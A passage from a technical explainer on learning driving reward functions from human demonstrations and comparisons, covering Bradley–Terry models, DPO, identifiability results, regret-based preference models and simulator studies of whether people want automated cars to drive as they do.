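But to use those numbers, the engineer has to assume a shared scale. The step from 2 to 3 has to mean as much as the step from 7 to 8, and a 7 has to mean the same on Friday as it did on Monday. If several people give scores, their 7s have to match as well. Suppose two passengers have the same reward function, but one uses the whole scale and the other never goes below 6. Averaging their scores gives the first passenger more influence for no good reason. If they scored different roads, the car would seem to have driven worse on the first passenger's roads.

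Scores may also depend on what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so after a smooth hour, a rater might give a slightly rough lane change a lower score. Comparisons avoid some of this, because a rater's general strictness cancels out in R(A) − R(B). An engineer who distrusts the scale can keep only the order of one person's scores for one scene and discard the size of the differences between them.

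### From comparisons to a driving model

After fitting a reward function, the engineer still has to make the car follow it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the driving model directly on the comparisons. It works for models that give each trajectory τ a probability π(τ) in a given scene. The model has usually already learned by imitation, and the engineer saves a frozen copy of it, the reference π_ref, before DPO training starts.

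Imagine for a moment that the engineer did know the reward function. A sensible goal would be a model that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference:

maximise: average R(τ) − β × average log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ))

Both averages run over trajectories that the model π produces. The second one measures how far π has moved from the reference, and β is the price of moving. (This β has a different job from the one that measures a person's reliability.) The best possible model turns out to be

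π\*(τ) = π_ref(τ) × exp(R(τ) / β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, replace R in the goal with the expression that this equation implies for it. The goal becomes β log Z minus β times the distance between π and π\*, measured in the same way as before. Z doesn't depend on π, so the goal is highest when the distance is zero.

Suppose the reference gives the 1-, 2- and 3-second gaps probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the passenger is cautious. With β at 1, the best model gives them 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25. With β at 4, the best model stays closer to the reference and gives them 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22.

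DPO reads the equation backwards. Any model π is the best model for *some* reward function, and solving for that function gives

R(τ) = β log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ)) + β log Z

Z is hard to compute, but Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both trajectories belong to the same scene and share the same Z, so it cancels. Writing w for the preferred trajectory and l for the rejected one, the probability of the person's answer is

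σ(β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

and the loss for that answer is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / π_ref(l)))

Training adjusts π to minimize the average loss over all the pairs. The method uses no separate reward function, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model of how people answer.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the passenger prefers the 2-second gap to the 1-second gap, and training moves the probabilities of the 1-, 2- and 3-second gaps from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.47, as it should. But if training moves them to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the loss falls further, to 0.26, even though the preferred gap has become *less* likely. The car now mostly keeps a 3-second gap, which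 the passenger was never asked about. The loss falls whenever the preferred trajectory becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so the engineer has to check where the rest of the probability has gone.

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) applies this loss to driving. For each scene, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, picks the best of 12 candidate trajectories in place of a human judge. *VL-DPO* then pairs the chosen trajectory with each of the other 11. Together, the 11 pairs contain at most 3.6 bits of information, because they all come from a single choice among 12 options.

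### One person who drives and also answers

Suppose the passenger who preferred the 2-second gap is also recorded following at 1 second while driving to work. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probability of each piece under a given reward function. The product is 0.547 × 0.378, or 0.206, for the hurried reward function and 0.108 × 0.832, or 0.090, for the cautious one. The probability of "hurried" is therefore 0.206 / (0.206 + 0.090), or about 0.70.

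The combined probability of 0.70 for "hurried" doesn't show that the two pieces of evidence conflict. The drive alone would have made "hurried" 0.84 likely, while the answer alone would have made "cautious" 0.69 likely. The multiplication assumes that the same reward function explains both. If this person wants one thing as a driver and another as a passenger, 0.70 is an average of the two roles and describes neither. The result also depends on how much of each kind of evidence the engineer happened to collect. If the passenger gives the same answer to a second, equally informative question, the probability of "hurried" drops to 0.51, and after a third it drops to 0.32.

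The engineer can test for the disagreement by allowing the person to have different reward functions for driving and for riding. Someone who is hurried as a driver and cautious as a passenger would produce this drive and this answer with probability 0.547 × 0.832, or 0.455, more than twice the probability under either reward function alone. One drive and one answer aren't enough to tell, because either could be a mistake, but more data would make the test quite powerful. Lowering β for the drive is a worse remedy, because it gives the answer more influence by treating the 1-second gap as clumsiness, when the person may have meant it.

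In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were more useful early on, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning. This supports the order that Palan and colleagues had chosen. But fine-tuning makes sense only if both sources reflect the same objective. If the driver who gives the demonstrations and the passenger who makes the comparisons want different things, the comparisons gradually replace the driver's objective with the passenger's, which might be what the engineer wants for a robotaxi. Jeon and colleagues regard combining several people's preferences fairly as an open problem.

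### What each source leaves undetermined

More data would reduce the uncertainty in these examples but would not remove all of it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much would remain if the engineer had unlimited data and knew exactly how people produce it. They do this by finding which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same.

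| Evidence, in unlimited quantity | What the engineer still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Drives by a perfect driver | Any change that leaves the same actions best wherever the driver goes |
| Drives by someone who errs according to the exponential formula | Shaping; how an action's reward divides among its possible results; rewards in situations nobody can reach |
| Exact total rewards for whole trajectories | Shaping that leaves every total the same; rewards in situations nobody can reach |
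| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | The same, plus a constant added to every total |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with Bradley–Terry errors | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Comparisons of fragments, with no errors | At least the overall scale, and sometimes much more |

Shaping adds bonuses that the driver later gives back. Reward functions can also differ in how they divide reward among the possible results of an action. Suppose the car pulls out to overtake, and the driver behind in the next lane makes room three times out of four. One reward function gives +1 if that driver makes room and −1 if not, which averages 0.5. Another gives 0.5 either way. A person would pull out equally often with either reward function, so no number of demonstrations on this road could tell them apart. But in a city where people make room only half the time,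 the first would average 0 and the second would still average 0.5. Asking the person to compare a clip in which the other driver makes room with one in which they don't would reveal the difference at once.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the evidence doesn't settle how reward is divided, and actions have different consequences in the new place, the learned reward there could be almost anything. This applies to all the demonstrations in the table. The result depends on the reward varying with what happens after an action, as it does here, and a simpler kind of reward function would avoid the problem. If the car will drive only where the engineer collected the data, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because all the remaining candidate rewards agree on the best action. The exception is error-free comparisons, which give only an order, and that isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is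 worth taking.

People's errors help show how strong a preference is. If a cautious passenger picks the 2-second gap over the 1-second gap 83% of the time, the engineer can invert σ to get a reward difference of 1.6. If the passenger picked it every time, the engineer would learn only that the difference is positive. But nobody answers the same question hundreds of times, so engineers combine answers from many people. An 83% majority could then mean that everyone has the same mild preference, or that 83% have a strong preference and the rest have the opposite one. A Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function fits a mild preference in both cases.

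The table is not enough to conclude that comparisons are better than demonstrations, because it leaves out how quickly each source approaches its limit and assumes that the model of human behaviour is correct. Skalse and colleagues leave the question of speed for future work. They also show that combining two sources leaves less undetermined when each settles something the other leaves open. But most sources leave fairly similar things open in any one environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments, as Cao and colleagues did for demonstrations.

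### Irrelevant features and missing options

Suppose that in every pair of clips, the car with the longer gap also drives more slowly. The passenger cares only about the gap, but a reward function that rewards low speed predicts the passenger's answers just as well. A car with that reward function would drive very slowly even on an empty motorway, which would earn it a high reward but annoy its passengers.

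Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of error systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, random errors in people's answers and missing information about the situation can all make it worse. When they optimised a wrongly learned reward, the program moved into situations that were unlike those in the comparisons and had a high learned reward but a low true reward. A few wrong predictions on the original clips may therefore look harmless until optimisation steers the car into situations where the formula is wrong.

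Imitation can fail in the same way. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) lists earlier work on such errors in imitation and in trial-and-error learning. In one example, the coin in a video game was always on the right, and programs learned to run right instead of to get the coin. Comparisons offer a remedy that passive recordings lack, because the engineer can make a pair in which both cars drive at the same speed and only the gap differs. This works only if someone suspects that speed is the problem.

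A judgement also covers only the options shown. Both of the passenger's clips stay behind the lorry. If the passenger would much rather have overtaken, they can still only say which clip is less tedious, and the engineer learns nothing directly about overtaking. The reward weights will still score overtaking on its progress and closeness, but if the passenger is frightened of merging, no clip has revealed it. In a similar example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the goal. A demonstration shows both, because the person could have steered the robot somewhere else.

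An engineer can reduce the problem by showing more varied options, or by including the person's own drive among them, as Palan and colleagues do. People also need a way to decline to choose. In the study described next, participants could answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Clips usually show a few seconds of a longer drive, so a person comparing them has to decide what counts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) questions the usual assumption that people add up the rewards within each clip. In one example, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another, a car that was about to hit the wall only scrapes it. The first clip has the higher reward total because it ends before anything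 bad happens, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the driving falls short of the best possible driving from the same starting point. If actions have predictable results, this is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best possible driving would earn from that moment on. Say that a scrape costs 1, a crash costs 10 and safe driving costs nothing. The first car starts at 0, loses nothing during the clip and ends at −10, so its regret is 10. The second starts at −1, because a scrape is the best it can hope for, loses 1 and ends at 0. Its regret is zero. Bradley–Terry with reward totals gives a 73% chance that people prefer the car about to crash. With regret in place of the totals, they almost certainly prefer the other one.

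To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid, with payoffs in dollars, and showed them pairs of short routes. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people who had understood the game. The average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual answer, was 0.62 for reward totals and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.50. Regret predicted the answers better than reward totals did, but left most of the variation unexplained. Learning with regret also led to near-optimal play more often when there were few answers, though both methods succeeded when there were many.

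If people compare equally long clips by total reward, adding a constant to the reward for every second also leaves their answers unchanged. But the constant can change how the car drives. A car that loses 1 for every second until it arrives will hurry to its destination, while a car that gains 1 for every second will try never to arrive. Comparisons of fragments with different lengths would distinguish these rewards, which is partly why they do so well in the table of Skalse and colleagues. Comparisons by regret distinguish them even when the lengths are equal, because the constant changes which driving is best.

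If people compare trajectories by regret but the engineer assumes they compare total reward, the fitted "reward" will measure how much each action loses compared with the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. This measure gives zero to the best action in any situation, so a perfectly handled emergency scores the same as an uneventful drive. It can still help choose the next action, but it shouldn't be used to measure how good a trip was.

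Judging by regret requires a person to recognise good driving. A passenger who doesn't know how quickly a car can brake may see a mistake where there was none. The regret model also assumes that people judge the decision rather than its outcome. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and nothing is coming, the decision is terrible even though the outcome is good. The delivery game had no element of chance, so it couldn't test which of the two people judge. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks.

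### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's answers closer to the engineer's formula instead of changing the formula. Using versions of the same delivery game, they tried showing people each route's reward total or regret, training them to calculate it, and rewording the question. The neutral wording of the question was "Which path do you prefer?"

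| Change | Target | Did answers move towards the target? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Reward total | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on the same game | Reward total | Yes | No |
| Train on the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train on one game, ask about another | Reward total | Yes | Yes |
| Train on one game, ask about another | Regret | No | Yes |
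| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Reward total | Slightly | Yes |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Not clearly | Yes |

Displaying the number had a strong effect, but it requires the engineer to know the reward function already. Training is more practical and worked well within one game. Training people to judge by regret didn't carry over to a new game, which the researchers attribute to fatigue, since regret is hard to calculate. In that experiment, untrained people already followed regret more closely than people trained to add up rewards followed reward totals. Training raters to add up rewards may therefore work against the way they naturally judge.

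Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random exits, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes, but the answers moved significantly towards judging the decisions instead. Each training or wording condition had only nine or ten participants, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

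Because all the participants had learned the payoffs beforehand, the researchers could tell that a change affected their answers and not what they wanted. Researchers can't set a passenger's payoffs for following a lorry, so they can't separate the two in this way. The same person could also give different answers to "Which car would you rather ride in?" and "Which car is driving better?", because the first is about comfort and the second is about competence. An engineer who pools those answers would repeat the mistake of pooling how people drive with how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting outcome judgements and decision judgements as separate datasets, because each contains information that the other lacks. They also cite studies in which people changed their answers when they learned that the answers would be used to train a program, sometimes overriding their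 own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. A passenger who likes a 1-second gap might therefore recommend 2 seconds for everyone else's car.

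## Simulator studies of whether people want to be driven as they drive

The person in the last example followed lorries 1 second behind when driving but preferred 2 seconds when riding. Several groups have tested whether real people's preferences also differ between driving and riding. Most recorded someone driving in a simulator, later played the recording back as an "automated" ride without telling the person it was their own driving, and compared their opinion of it with their opinion of other rides. The results disagree, partly because the researchers used different rides for comparison and asked different questions.

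### Fifteen students and their own driving in disguise

Basu and colleagues recruited 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, for two sessions. In the first, each student drove a 9.6-mile course on a classroom projection screen, using a desktop steering wheel and pedals. In the second, the simulated car drove them through parts of the course in four styles. Two styles came from the student's own drive and a different student's drive. The researchers demonstrated the other two, one aggressive and one defensive, or had someone else demonstrate them.

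In pilot runs, a few people recognised their own drives from the simulator's quirks, and one remembered stopping too early because the brake was tight. To make the drives harder to recognise, the researchers adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out some of the car's sideways wobble on the expressway, but they did not change the gaps to other cars.

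They gave each style a defensiveness score by averaging measurements such as headway, braking distance before a junction and speed in a turn. The students rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The students preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own (p = .0121, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one in 80 such studies).

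That figure probably overstates the evidence a little, because the calculation treats about 60 choices as independent although only 15 people made them. Nine students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, which implies that the other six gave their own style top marks throughout, perhaps jointly with another. The effect also varied between tasks:

| Task | What the car does | Preferred style compared with own |
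|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes lane when the car ahead slows down, then merges back | Less defensive on average, not significant |
| 2 | The same, with a fast car coming up in the next lane and steady traffic to merge into | Significantly more defensive |
| 3 | Stops at a traffic light, then turns left on green | Significantly more defensive |
| 4 | Turns right on green without stopping | No significant difference |

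Task 1 wasn't a fair test of whether people want a ride more cautious than their own driving. The "defensive" car scored −0.22, on a scale where the average student was at about 0, so many students had left more room than it did. For them, only the other student's drive might have been more cautious. But some of them didn't seem to want more caution. One complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although that ride was the student's own drive.

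The students were also poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of them failed to pick it out of four options, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only .40 with the defensiveness of their real style, but .86 with that of the style they preferred (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

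The causation could also run the other way. A student who enjoys a ride may assume that it resembles their own driving, since few people believe they drive unpleasantly. The students gave both ratings in the same short interview, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

### When people liked their own driving best

A study at the University of Leeds seems to contradict this. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022) used a simulator with a full car body inside a dome that moves to imitate the forces of driving. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 87, drove along British rural and urban roads with parked cars, hedges and bus stops but no moving traffic. They then experienced the same route driven by a replay of their own drive and by three automated controllers, without knowing that one of the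 drives was theirs.

The researchers built two of the controllers to imitate human driving, using data on 35 earlier drivers. One, called Slow, took its speeds from the slower half of those drivers, and the other, called Fast, from the faster half. The third controller kept to a fixed line and couldn't steer around parked cars, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. A beep sounded whenever the road changed. Participants then pressed one button if the car's behaviour felt safe, natural or comfortable, and another if it didn't. The researchers excluded one participant who pressed the buttons far more often than everyone else.

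| Ride | Average speed (m/s) | Sideways jerk (m/s³) | Positive presses per road condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fast | 21.1 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Own drive | 20.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

People's own drives received the most positive presses, but only the difference from Fast was statistically significant. The lead over Slow could easily be chance, and the three rides didn't differ significantly in negative presses over the whole route. In the urban sections alone, Slow received about twice as many negative presses as people's own drives, 0.24 against 0.12. Own drives did worse in the country than in town, with 0.25 negative presses. (The paper's abstract has this the other way round, but the results section gives these figures.)

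A preference for gentle driving can't alone explain the participants' ratings, because their own drives were almost as quick as Fast and had the most sideways jerk of the three. However, both controllers had particular faults. Fast became unpleasant in sharp rural bends, and Slow drove closest to the edge of the road, which people objected to near kerbs and parked cars. The study did not offer a ride that was slow and also left more room at the side.

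### A cautious alternative

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) came closer to that ride in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, using a moving simulator in Kempten, Germany, and a digital copy of a real country road with more than 30 bends. Oncoming lorries appeared at four fixed points. Ten of the 42 people who started stopped because of motion sickness, so the results come from the other 32, whose average age was 29.

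The study concerned steering. The simulator controlled the speed even while participants drove, and it recorded their line without their knowledge. They were later driven along that same line and in three designed styles, in clear weather and in rain. The "sportive" style cut corners strongly, and the "rail" style aimed for the centre of the lane. The "passive" style cut corners only slightly, moved away from oncoming lorries, and had the lowest limits on acceleration. Those limits also made it take some bends more slowly, so comparisons with it did not test steering alone.

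| Style | Comfort (of 10) | Satisfaction (of 10) | Naturalness of control (of 10) | Trust (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| Rail | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Own drive | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Sportive | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 |

The passive style scored significantly higher than people's own driving on comfort, satisfaction and trust. One reason was how the styles reacted to oncoming lorries. Participants rated how relaxed they felt during the rides, and when a lorry approached, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.66 with their own steering but hardly changed with the passive style (1.34 to 1.31). Only 15% of participants said afterwards that they had clearly noticed differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming traffic, so asking them what they wanted the car to do near lorries might not have revealed this preference.

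These results fit the Leeds ones better than the main findings suggest. In both studies, people preferred their own driving to a faster or sportier ride. Whether they preferred it to a cautious ride seems to depend on how good the cautious ride was. The Slow style passed too close to parked cars and was less popular in town, while the passive style gave lorries more room and was preferred. We therefore learn little about what people want from a study that reports that they like their own driving but doesn't describe the alternatives.

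### Natural is not the same as comfortable

The results also depend on what participants are asked. The positive button in Leeds covered "safe", "natural" and "comfortable" together, and a person's own drive could easily feel natural without being especially comfortable. Haselberger and colleagues asked about these separately. Participants found their own drives about as natural as the rail style, and the small difference from the passive style wasn't significant, but their own drives scored lower on comfort.

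Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, tested the distinction directly, also in the Leeds simulator. They told 24 participants that a natural style was the one "closest to your own driving" and that a comfortable style caused no uneasiness. Participants rode with recordings of two other people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive, and with a neural-network controller trained on ten people's driving.

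Each participant judged comfort on one day and naturalness on another. Overall, participants found the defensive recording clearly the most comfortable. The odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times as great for it as for the aggressive recording, but the odds of a higher naturalness rating were only about twice as great. The researchers then divided participants by their scores on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, a taste for intense and risky experiences. The 11 with higher scores found the aggressive recording about as natural as the defensive one, but much less comfortable. They apparently recognised it as the way they drive but didn't want to be driven that way.

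This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want whatever they think is their own style. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. Students in Basu's study were asked whether a ride was like their own driving moments after rating it, and those who had just praised it might well have said yes for that reason. Peng and colleagues gave people several days to forget their first opinion. The comparison isn't exact, because one study measured everyday preference and the other comfort, and 11 people is also a small group.

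Participants in Kempten also had trouble recognising their own driving. After each ride they chose one of four descriptions, and for rides with their own steering they chose "similar to mine" 48% of the time. At the end, only 18% said they had clearly recognised their own drive, and 23% said they had noticed no resemblance.

### Motion, traffic and the quality of the replay

A passenger in a static simulator sees the car brake but doesn't feel it. Basu and colleagues warn that this may have affected how fast their rides seemed. *How the driver wants to be driven*, by Scherer, Dettmann and colleagues, has the same limitation. In their static simulator in Chemnitz, 40 people rode as passengers in replays of their own driving and squeezed a lever when they felt uncomfortable. In interviews, 88% mentioned the gap to the car in front and 78% mentioned braking, but only 25% mentioned lane-keeping.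 Although participants couldn't feel the braking, one person's lever reading peaked as the car stopped, during the ride with the hardest final braking. To find out how braking should feel, the team moved to a real car on a test track.

Missing motion can't by itself explain why some studies find a preference for caution, because Haselberger and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found one in moving simulators. But it may have exaggerated the result in Basu's study. According to earlier work that Haselberger and colleagues cite, people who drive without feeling the car's motion tend to go too fast and accelerate too hard. The students' recorded drives may therefore have been more aggressive than their everyday driving, and the gentler style they preferred may have been closer to how they drive on real roads. However, most of them said the simulator was fairly similar to their daily driving.

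The traffic also differed. The Leeds road had no other moving traffic, so passengers could object to how the car handled a bend or a parked car, but not to how closely it followed another vehicle. Headway and distance made up most of the defensiveness score in Basu's expressway tasks. If people want more caution mainly around other moving vehicles, the Leeds study would have missed that preference. The same preference would also explain why oncoming lorries made such a difference in Kempten.

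Replaying a recorded drive is a hard test of whether people like their own style, because the recording includes every late correction and misjudged bend from one drive in an unfamiliar simulator. Basu and colleagues smoothed their recordings a little. Haselberger and colleagues replayed each person's line exactly and compared it with smooth, computer-controlled alternatives. Half of their participants had never used a driving simulator. In their second session, Scherer and colleagues offered people rides from a pool of 16 recordings without driving errors.

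Inverse reinforcement learning would treat many of those corrections as random errors and look for the preference behind them. A car that followed the inferred reward function might therefore drive more smoothly than the person did. The replay experiments show that even a faithful replay of a person's own drive can be a worse ride than a stranger's cautious style, but they don't show that people would reject a car that followed their own inferred objective.

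Age may also matter, though the evidence is unclear. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues summarise a 2018 simulator study by Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, in which younger drivers found their own style more comfortable and drivers over 60 preferred other people's. According to Peng and colleagues, the older group preferred the faster driving of younger people. Older drivers may drive slowly to allow for their slower reactions, which an automated car doesn't need to do. But the students in Basu's study were even younger than the younger drivers in this one, and they preferred a more cautious style than their own.

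### Real cars

Haselberger and colleagues list 20 earlier studies of driving-style preferences, only two of which took place in ordinary motorway traffic. One of these, *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), tested Mercedes-Benz employees on a 71-kilometre motorway route near Stuttgart. None of them worked on driver assistance. Traffic jams and equipment failures reduced the sample from 59 to 42.

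Participants drove the first half of the route as they liked. For the way back, the researchers asked them to demonstrate how they would want an automated car to drive. Participants hardly changed their driving, even though this request seems a sensible way to get demonstrations that reflect what a passenger wants. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), they averaged 0.38 on the way out and 0.36 on the way back, which wasn't a significant difference. The scale combined top speed, time gaps and time spent above the speed limit.

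Afterwards the participants rode the route in the passenger seat of a second car, which the researchers presented as highly automated but which actually used ordinary driver assistance with a safety driver at the wheel. It kept to speed limits, never exceeded 130 km/h and averaged 0.18 on the same scale, so it drove much more defensively than most participants. When the researchers asked which driving styles they would want in an automated car, 26 of the 42 chose this car's style, either alone or along with others.

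Some of the 26 were probably choosing a style close to their own rather than a more cautious one, since 23 of the 42 already drove much as the car did. Participants whose driving resembled the car's also found it more comfortable than those who drove more aggressively, with average ratings of 2.26 and 1.83 on a scale from −3 to 3. Safety ratings showed no such relationship. The more aggressive drivers therefore found the car safe and comfortable, but might have preferred a slightly livelier style. Only three of the 42 were aggressive drivers on the researchers' scale, so the study provides little evidence about such people.

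The demonstration may have failed because participants wanted roughly their own style, which the comfort ratings partly support. Or they may have found it hard to drive differently on request, or to imagine from the driver's seat what they would like as a passenger. Those who described themselves as sporty tended to score higher, which suggests that participants knew their own driving fairly well in one sense, but knowing that they drove faster than their colleagues is easier than recognising their own driving from the passenger seat.

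Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues also describe a 2016 test-track experiment in which Yusof and colleagues compared people with high and low sensation-seeking scores. Both groups found a defensive style more comfortable than an assertive one in a bend, and both preferred the defensive style when the car crossed a speed hump. When the car accelerated at a junction, only the low scorers clearly preferred the defensive style. As in Basu's study, the preference for caution depended on the manoeuvre.

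### Trust in the car

People may want an automated car to drive cautiously partly because they doubt its abilities. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, people read scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, and for each gave the speed at which they would drive and the speed they would want from an automated car. On average, they wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. Those who trusted automated cars least wanted a lower speed than their own, while those who trusted them most wanted almost exactly their own speed.

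Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) reports a survey that found the same pattern across more kinds of driving behaviour. The 352 respondents described their own speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then what they would expect from a self-driving car. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but those who said they trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted the car to drive as they did.

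Respondents in both studies compared how they believe they drive with a ride they imagined, without getting into a car or a simulator. Basu's students were often wrong about how they drive, so a trusting respondent who asks for a car that drives "like me" may be asking for something gentler than their real driving. Neither study changed anyone's trust, so trust may not be what narrows the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven. Perhaps people who like technology are less bothered by fast driving.

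Still, the explanation is plausible. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control, and a passenger who doubts that the car has seen a lorry will want more room than one who is sure it has. If the explanation is right, some of the preference for caution might fade with experience. In the Mercedes study, trust rose slightly after a single ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5, whether or not the car drove like the participant. Haselberger and colleagues expect that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. Preferences collected from first-time passengers could therefore go out of date.

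### Accurate about the driver, wrong about the passenger

Recordings of the person who drives 1 second behind the car ahead but prefers to ride 2 seconds behind it may be enough to show that person's objective as a driver. But no number of recordings will show the preference for 2 seconds, because the person has no reason to drive that way.

The engineer might try to correct for this by making every car somewhat more defensive than its owner. Basu and colleagues suggest learning how far people's preferences deviate from their driving, which would keep the demonstrations useful as a starting point. The Florida Atlantic survey gives this some support, since people who drove more aggressively also wanted a more aggressive car. But a single correction for all situations won't work if the deviation varies as much as it did in Basu's study, where it differed significantly between tasks (p = .0101).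 A correction learned at traffic lights would have made the car leave even more room for the student who already thought it left too much. The correction might also have to shrink as the passenger comes to trust the car.

Asking people to demonstrate the ride they want is easy, but in the Mercedes study they drove almost the same way as before. Asking them whether the car should drive as they do isn't much better. Many of Basu's students would presumably have said yes, but a car that copied their recorded driving would have been more aggressive than the one they preferred. It's more reliable to let people experience two or more rides and ask which they prefer, without mentioning whose driving it is.

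## Experiments that learn a driving reward from a person's answers

An engineer who asks people which of two rides they prefer has to decide which two to show. In the lorry example, the best pair of clips was about 19 times as informative as the worst. To choose informative pairs, Sadigh and colleagues wrote a program that uses the answers so far to design each new question, a method called active querying. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the fullest account of it.

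### Choosing the next question

The program assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. At the start, all weights up to a fixed overall size are equally likely. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of possible weights from the current distribution.
2. Search for a traffic scene, and two trajectories in it, for which either answer would remove as much of the distribution as possible.
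3. Show the person both trajectories and record the choice.
4. Reduce the probability of the weights that disagree with the choice.

People make mistakes, so the program never rules out any weights completely. If some weights give the chosen trajectory the higher reward, their probability stays the same. If they give it a reward that is lower by d, the program multiplies their probability by exp(−d). Sadigh uses this rule in place of the Bradley–Terry formula because it is faster to compute with. Since the program can't know the answer in advance, it scores each question by the less useful of the two answers:

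score = min(share removed if the person picks A, share removed if the person picks B)

With hurried and cautious passengers equally likely, the lorry questions score as follows:

| Question | Removed if the person picks the shorter gap | Removed if the person picks the longer gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s or 3 s? | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 1 s or 2 s? | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 s or 3 s? | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |

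The last question scores zero because both kinds of passenger prefer the 2-second gap to the 3-second gap, so the more likely answer would change nothing.

Sadigh proves that choosing the best question at each step is not much worse than planning all the questions together. To remove 95% as much probability as the best possible plan, the program needs about three times as many questions. The proof assumes that the search always finds the best question, but it may not. The proof also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which would give two identical clips a perfect score. Either answer would halve the probability of all weights equally, which is the largest removal the score allows, but the engineer would learn nothing. The simpler rule avoids this problem because identical clips remove nothing under it.

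*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that a program that only tries to reduce its uncertainty may choose questions that people find very hard to answer. It proposes balancing how informative a correct answer would be against how confidently the person can give it.

Sadigh first tested active querying with a simulated user that answered every question perfectly according to hidden weights. The weights applied to five features: closeness to the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the one other car. Sadigh compared the learned weights with the hidden ones using the average cosine of the angle between them, which starts at 0 and would be 1 for a perfect match.

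Active querying did better than two simpler methods by margins far too large to be chance. One picked two plausible sets of weights at random and showed the best drive for each. The other chose from a fixed collection of trajectory pairs. Active querying beat the fixed collection only when the program had to produce trajectories that a car could drive. Designing new pairs no longer helped when Sadigh let the methods choose differences in the features directly, without any trajectories.

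A program that invents its own scenes can also present people with dilemmas in which every option is bad, which recordings of ordinary driving almost never contain.

### Ten questions per person

Sadigh then had real people answer ten questions each. Their sessions began with a ready-made distribution over the weights, rather than with all weights equally likely, and the answers were meant to personalise it. Afterwards, the participants used a seven-point scale to rate drives based on their learned weights, on slightly altered weights and on heavily altered weights.

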